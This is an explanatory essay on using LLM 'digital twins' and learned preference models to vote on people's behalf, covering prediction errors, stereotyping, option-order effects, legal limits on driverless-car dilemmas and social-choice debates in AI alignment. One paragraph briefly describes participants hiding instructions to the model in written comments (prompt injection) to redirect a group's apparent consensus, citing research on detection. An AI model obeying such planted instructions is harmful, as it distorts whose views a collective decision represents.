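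Collective results can be more accurate than individual predictions because independent errors cancel out, but also for two less reassuring reasons. The first is that a model can do fairly well by predicting only which projects are generally popular. Without any information about individual students, GPT-4 Turbo still put about 70 percent of the pairs of Zurich projects in the right order. The second is that a stable voting rule can choose mostly the same winners despite many mistakes in the predicted ballots. In Aarau, the proportional rule called equal shares kept 84 percent of the winning projects even when the researchers removed 80 percent of the voters.

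### Copies that are too alike

A model can predict the winner correctly and still leave out a minority's views. Suppose 60 percent of a group support a proposal and 40 percent oppose it, and the model predicts the more likely answer for every member. The proposal still wins a majority vote, but its predicted support is 100 percent. If a voting rule designed to give the 40 percent a fair share of the decisions used these predictions, it would give them no share.

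*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that when a model simulated survey respondents one by one, it often gave the most probable answer with little or no variation. Asking the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer generally worked better. But these percentages don't show how each person would vote, and *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) points out that rules such as equal shares require data on which voter supported which project.

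Giving a model more personal information helps less than one might expect. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. Accuracy in the table is 100 percent minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people, with 1 being perfect.

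| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full set of earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures. The twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave when it had only demographic facts than to those of the people the twins represented. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

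*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that an earlier test of the same kind of twin found a more flattering accuracy of 71.7 percent, or about 88 percent of how consistently people repeat their own answers. However, much of such a score can be achieved without any information about the person.

Predictions about individuals were better in the abortion trial, probably because GPT-4o received long answers on the topic itself and ratings of similar statements. The twins had to extrapolate from personality tests and pricing questions to unrelated subjects. A designer who wants a model to vote on organ allocation should therefore ask people about organ allocation, which takes more of their time.

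### Stereotypes, skew and the order of the options

Language models can understate differences within groups and exaggerate differences between them. In one American survey, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Llama-70B, found that political views explained 60 to 69 percent of the variation in simulated answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was too large. Within each party, the spread of opinion was about 60 percent of the human level for Gemma, and less than half for a GPT model on one survey.

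A language model standing in for a conservative who supports abortion rights, for example, is likely to vote in line with the party's usual position. Such ballots would make the electorate look more polarised than it is, and compromises that many people would accept could lose.

In a related result, the Zurich students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district or preferred category, whereas GPT-4 Turbo followed these stated interests more rigidly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students were also thinking of other people's needs, which weren't in the short profiles.

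Some errors favour particular opinions or people. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If an employer used twins to decide whether to adopt such an algorithm, the vote would lean towards approval. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals and college-educated people more accurately.

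The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. Reversing the list of Zurich projects changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that it had slightly less in common with the original than a random ranking would. GPT-4 Turbo was more stable, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up its ranking. The researchers had no comparable test of the students, who may also be sensitive to order. Gudiño and colleagues found that some models gave the same answer less than 70 percent of the time when two proposals changed places. Designers can detect this inconsistency by asking every question in both orders, but they still have to decide what to do with contradictory answers.

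Written opinions also let participants manipulate the result in a new way, by hiding instructions to the model in a comment (prompt injection). Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies how such attacks can amplify one view or redirect a group's apparent consensus, and how detection and further training can make models more resistant.

### Keeping people's own ballots

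A computer can also help with a complicated vote without predicting anyone's preferences. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee of 38 residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, that divided CHF 378,901 among 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects. The residents cast their own votes, and an algorithm combined them.

The algorithm extends the method of equal shares, which gives every voter the same virtual budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it. Suppose four voters have CHF 4,000 to spend, or 1,000 each. Three support a concert costing 1,800 and a play costing 2,200, and the fourth wants a workshop costing 1,000. Funding the most popular projects first would spend everything on the concert and the play. Under equal shares, the three pay 600 each for the concert and have 1,200 left between them, too little for the play. The fourth voter's 1,000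 pays for the workshop. Practical versions add steps for spending leftover money.

In Winterthur, residents also agreed on eight goals for the funding and voted on how much each should matter. Small groups discussed how well the proposals served these goals, and the algorithm gave the groups' evaluations their own virtual budgets. For each funded project, it produced a "voting receipt" showing how much support came from individual votes and how much from the groups. Residents can check a receipt against the votes they cast, which they could not do if it were based on a model's predictions of what they wanted.

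The residents could also change their minds during the discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, starting from their stated views. This saves time, but an agent's change of position doesn't show that the same argument would have convinced the person it represents.

The Winterthur method takes several meetings, which is reasonable for an annual budget but not for a hundred food deliveries a day. One compromise is to use predictions only for people who don't vote. Majumdar and colleagues simulated this by removing the ballots of Aarau residents with little political engagement, little digital skill or little trust in institutions, then replacing them with a model's predictions. This restored more of the original result than doing the same for randomly chosen residents. But all these people had voted and answered surveys about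 their preferences. Real abstainers often leave no such information, so predictions for them would probably be worse.

Fish and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently for important decisions. The model would write the statements, and participants would then vote on them alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the model's list unless a participant's statement revealed a large enough group that the list had failed to represent. This check uses real votes, so it works even if the model's predictions are wrong. However, it can detect a neglected group only if somebody has written a statement that the group supports.

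## Can a vote settle an ethical question?

Checking a system against real voters can show whether it has learned what people want, but not whether a machine should follow the majority. The argument for relying on society's preferences starts from the lack of agreed principles. Noothigattu and colleagues quote earlier work on fairness in machine learning, which held that designers without a true ethical standard must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". They use a vote to supply that approximation, as a last resort for finding the outcome that people consider least catastrophic. Because a vote always gives an answer, it can also decide cases not covered by any principles that designers add later.

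*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) distinguishes three reasons for building machines that follow society's views: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer not to choose an ethical theory themselves, and a crowd may judge better than an individual. The third reason is hard to reconcile with the other two, because claiming that crowds judge better requires a standard of what is better. Using the crowd's opinion as the standard would be circular, and any other standard is an ethical view that somebody chose beforehand.

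### When the majority wants something wrong or unlawful

A majority can want something that the law forbids. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, and the ninth strictly prohibits choosing between victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. TU Braunschweig (2023) reports that the German Road Traffic Act now contains a version of the rule, which requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics.

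Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly preferred to spare the young. Suppose their average weights are 2.5 for a girl and 1 for an elderly person. A car that must hit either one girl or two elderly people would save the girl, by 2.5 to 2. Under the German rule, each person must count the same, so the car may consider at most the number of victims. If it does, it would save the two elderly people.

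Noothigattu and colleagues put the law before the vote, but that order doesn't guarantee compliance with the German rule. The rule excludes certain grounds for choosing whom to save but doesn't dictate the choice, so a car could check the law, find no required answer, hold the vote and break the law by counting ballots based on age. To comply, designers have to change the preference models themselves, for example by giving every human character the same weight.

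Most of the 23 features in the Moral Machine models count characters by sex, age, fitness or profession, so this would remove much of what the models learned. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should decide who lives. They also point out that the features leave out the probability and severity of harm.

The majority may not hold the forbidden view, since most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it as an option. Even so, putting the law first protects people only where a suitable law exists. Without one, voters' prejudices are still counted in their ballots.

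In its eighth rule, the commission objects to programming such choices by any method, because real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation to be standardised. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Judges decide culpability afterwards, when they know the circumstances, and the commission doubted that programmers could turn such judgments into instructions written in advance. A defender of voting can answer that a car without instructions for a dilemma will still hit somebody. That is a good reason to have some rule, but a simple one, such as braking hard and staying in lane, would also meet that need.

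### From what people prefer to what is right

A majority's preference may be mistaken even when it is lawful. Even if most people would save the larger group, we can conclude from this that a car should do the same only by assuming that machines should do what most people prefer, which is a moral claim that no survey can establish.

Several critics of the Moral Machine make this kind of objection. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* describes the experiment as essentially a market survey of whether the public will accept a dangerous technology. The philosopher Hubert Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calls the approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation" and considers computational social choice a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022), summarising Etienne's work under the same title, describes the moral judgments the website recorded as fickle, contradictory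 and error-prone.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using moral dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misunderstands their purpose. Philosophers typically vary a dilemma to find out which detail changes people's judgment, and then ask whether that detail ought to matter. The judgments are the starting point for this reasoning, so a system that fits weights to them and acts on the result omits the second step.

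*Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* separates criticism of the experiment's method from criticism based on law and public morality. Better questions and a more representative sample could address the first kind but not the second.

There are two ways to defend the vote, and they need different evidence. One is that the result is evidence of what is right. As with Condorcet's jury theorem, this defence works only if people tend towards the right answer, and without agreed principles nobody can check whether they do.

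The other defence treats the vote as a fair way to decide among people who disagree. A parliament's vote for a tax rate doesn't prove that the rate is correct, but it gives the government authority to collect the tax. This defence is stronger because it doesn't require the majority to be right. However, a parliament's authority also depends on members knowing what they are deciding, hearing objections and being able to reverse the decision. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered questions on a website built to study their judgments, and did not authorise any car to do anything. The Pittsburgh food charity comes closer to meeting these conditions, since its participants knew what their models were for and most inspected the models before use.

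### When satisfying preferences entrenches injustice

A procedure can treat every voter's preferences alike and still preserve an unfair starting point. Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue this in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's state schools as an example. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity allowed. The district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but segregation got worse.

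Robertson and Salehi report that schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice, so better matching would not have solved this. Suppose a town has two schools with 100 places each. A hundred richer families live near the better-funded school and rank it first. A hundred poorer families live near the other, have no car or school bus, and rank their own school first. The algorithm can give every family its first choice, and the schools will still be completely segregated by income.

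Robertson and Salehi write that such systems assume that people have fixed preferences over the options, that these preferences express everything relevant about their needs and values, and that combining them shows what is best for the group. Their interviews with San Francisco parents cast doubt on the assumption that preferences are fixed. Parents relied heavily on other parents for information, and well-off white parents said their peers preferred the same few schools, which often had more children like theirs.

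The second assumption fails when the option people want isn't on the list. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good school. Parents couldn't express this by ranking the existing schools. The district gave priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

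San Francisco's algorithm matched children to school places and used no learned models, so the comparison with virtual democracy is imperfect. Its families ranked schools for their own children, while the Pittsburgh voters judged how to treat recipients in general, and people can vote for a fairer distribution than they would choose for themselves. Robertson and Salehi also accept that combining preferences can build trust when participants have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the Pittsburgh project. The criticism of the fixed list still applies, though, because the Pittsburgh models could be used to choose which pantry should get the bread, but not to propose that the city tackle the poverty that makes pantries necessary.

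### The choices that come before any vote

Baum argues that designers who let society decide still have to make three ethical decisions themselves.

*Standing* is the question of whose views count. A driverless car can save its occupants time by going faster or spare everyone else pollution by going slower. If it learns only from its occupants, nobody else has standing. Giving "everyone" standing means deciding whether to include children (about a quarter of people are under 15), future generations, who can't answer questions, and animals, which suffer from decisions they can't vote on.

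*Measurement* is the question of how to find out what those people think. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from minus 6 percent to infinity. At the lowest rate, a harm ten years away counts almost twice as much as the same harm today, and at the highest it counts for nothing.

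*Aggregation* is the question of how to combine the views. Designers have to choose a rule, such as Borda or Copeland, and decide whether each person counts once. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from every interaction, so people who wrote to it repeatedly had more influence, and they taught it obscenities.

Holding another vote doesn't remove these decisions, because that vote also needs voters, questions and a rule. Suppose a car's speed affects 100 people. The 30 who own such cars want it to go fast, and the other 70 want it to go slowly. If only the owners vote on who should have a vote, they can keep it to themselves, whereas all 100 people could vote to include everyone. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

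In Pittsburgh, participants proposed how many votes each group should have, but the researchers had already chosen those participants and decided to average their proposals. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) found similar arrangements in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, for which they analysed 56 publications on participatory projects and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. Organisers often decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each would play. In some public projects, legislation required the use of an AI tool, so participants could influence how officials used it but not whether they did. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* that in standard allocation problems the designer also sets the goal, and participants only report which items they prefer.

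Baum's argument shows that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by leaving them to the public. It doesn't show that they should use fixed principles instead. Someone who programs a car to maximise welfare must also decide whether to count the welfare of animals and future people. Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether to use a vote at all.

The same dispute has reached language models. In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer, Freedman and others argue that social choice should guide how developers deal with conflicting human feedback. They emphasise properties such as anonymity and resistance to near-copies of an option and to strategic misreporting. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) object that combining people's preferences can't replace moral reasoning and only moves the moral choices somewhere less visible.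 They question anonymity, for example, because a person's role or experience can be a good reason to give their view more weight.

Under either position, developers do better to choose the voting rule knowingly, because fitting a reward model already amounts to holding a vote. They can use social choice theory to work out what each rule implies. They still have to decide which implications they should accept, and this is the moral question that Baum and Slavkovik say remains.

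### Which objections apply to real votes

Some of these objections would disappear if the people themselves voted on every case, and others would not.

| Objection | If the people vote themselves | What learned models add |
|---|---|---|
| The majority may want something wrong | Remains | A model can learn a bias that its owner would reject |
| Preferences don't show what is right | Remains | Nobody has approved the particular decision |
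| Unequal circumstances shape preferences | Remains | The model records the choice but not the missing school bus |
| Somebody must choose the voters, questions and rule | Remains | Somebody must also choose the features and the learning method |
| The predictions may be wrong | Disappears | Errors can favour one side |
| Voters may change their minds | Disappears | The model keeps voting the old way |

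The objections philosophers press hardest therefore apply to voting itself, and making the models more accurate won't resolve them. The last two objections apply only to the proxy. Delgado and colleagues describe a project in which a participant's model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences changed. A charity could deal with this by asking voters to renew their models every year and letting them withdraw at any time.

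A model of people's preferences also can't revise them in response to an argument. Revel and Pénigaud emphasise that the setting of a decision shapes people's preferences, so a preference recorded in one setting may not carry over to another. They think AI tools for collecting preferences could help people find common ground, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

### Setting limits before the vote

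One alternative keeps the vote but limits it to permissible options. Baum and Slavkovik divide a moral decision into three stages. The machine first identifies and weighs the morally relevant facts about each option, then decides which options are permissible, and finally chooses among those. People's preferences can settle this last choice without making a forbidden option permissible.

A forbidden option can change the result of a vote if the system removes it after counting rather than before. In the example of three voters who rank the options a, b, c and two who rank them b, c, a, suppose that c is forbidden. If the system removes c before counting, a wins by three votes to two. If it counts all three options and then removes c, b wins by 7 Borda points to 6.

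Strict limits can also leave no option, as when every possible manoeuvre breaks a rule. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the system could then pick the least objectionable option, ask a person or delay the decision, though a car can't do the last two.

Limits on voting can protect individuals as well as principles. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's idea that some matters are for one person to decide, whatever others prefer. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, a public vote on nudity shouldn't override that choice. They suggest that in shared systems, a doctor or a representative of an affected group might have a veto. Sen proved that no rule can always respect such rights and also meet other basic conditions, so designers would have to decide how far the rights extend.

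### Combining reasons instead of preferences

Designers can also combine reasons. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph from the Vietnam War.

| Consideration | Remove the photograph | Leave it online |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

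If an option is permissible when at least two considerations support it, the system's only permissible option is to leave the photograph online. If one consideration against an option is enough to forbid it, neither option is permissible. People can now inspect the reasons, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

The usual problems with voting arise again when several people supply the reasons. Suppose a hospital committee will count heavy drinking against a kidney patient only if drinking would damage the new kidney and it is fair to consider the habit.

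| Committee member | Would it damage the kidney? | Is it fair to consider? | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A vote on the reasons would count drinking against the patient, but a vote on the conclusion would not. Collecting reasons is still useful because the committee can see where its members disagree. The first question is medical, so evidence might settle it, while the second is ethical.

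### Discussion and human judgment

Discussion lets people respond to such evidence and change their minds, which a count of existing preferences does not. Robertson and Salehi want families to deliberate about which features of a school should matter and how the system should rank its priorities. They describe how, in 2014, a doctoral student showed San Francisco officials a simulation of a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from under-served neighbourhoods. The simulation indicated that the change would hinder equal access, and the officials decided against it.

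Seth Baum doubts that groups reliably reach better ethical views. Groups can fall into groupthink or favour their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Discussion also takes time, which poorer participants may not have. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues called full participation an absurd ideal because it would leave participants no life of their own.

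To save time, a group can discuss the features, limits and voting rule once and leave the daily cases to the models. Participants should answer the training questions after that discussion, because otherwise the models will represent the opinions people held before they heard each other.

The remaining alternative is to let a person make the final decision, as the dispatcher did in the Pittsburgh design. A person can notice that a case is unusual, and others can ask them to explain the choice. But a dispatcher who always overruled the models would bring back the old uneven distribution, and one who never did would add nothing, so the charity would have to record and review the overrides.

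People can only set limits for driverless cars beforehand and examine accidents afterwards. The German commission recommended that an independent public agency collect the lessons systematically.
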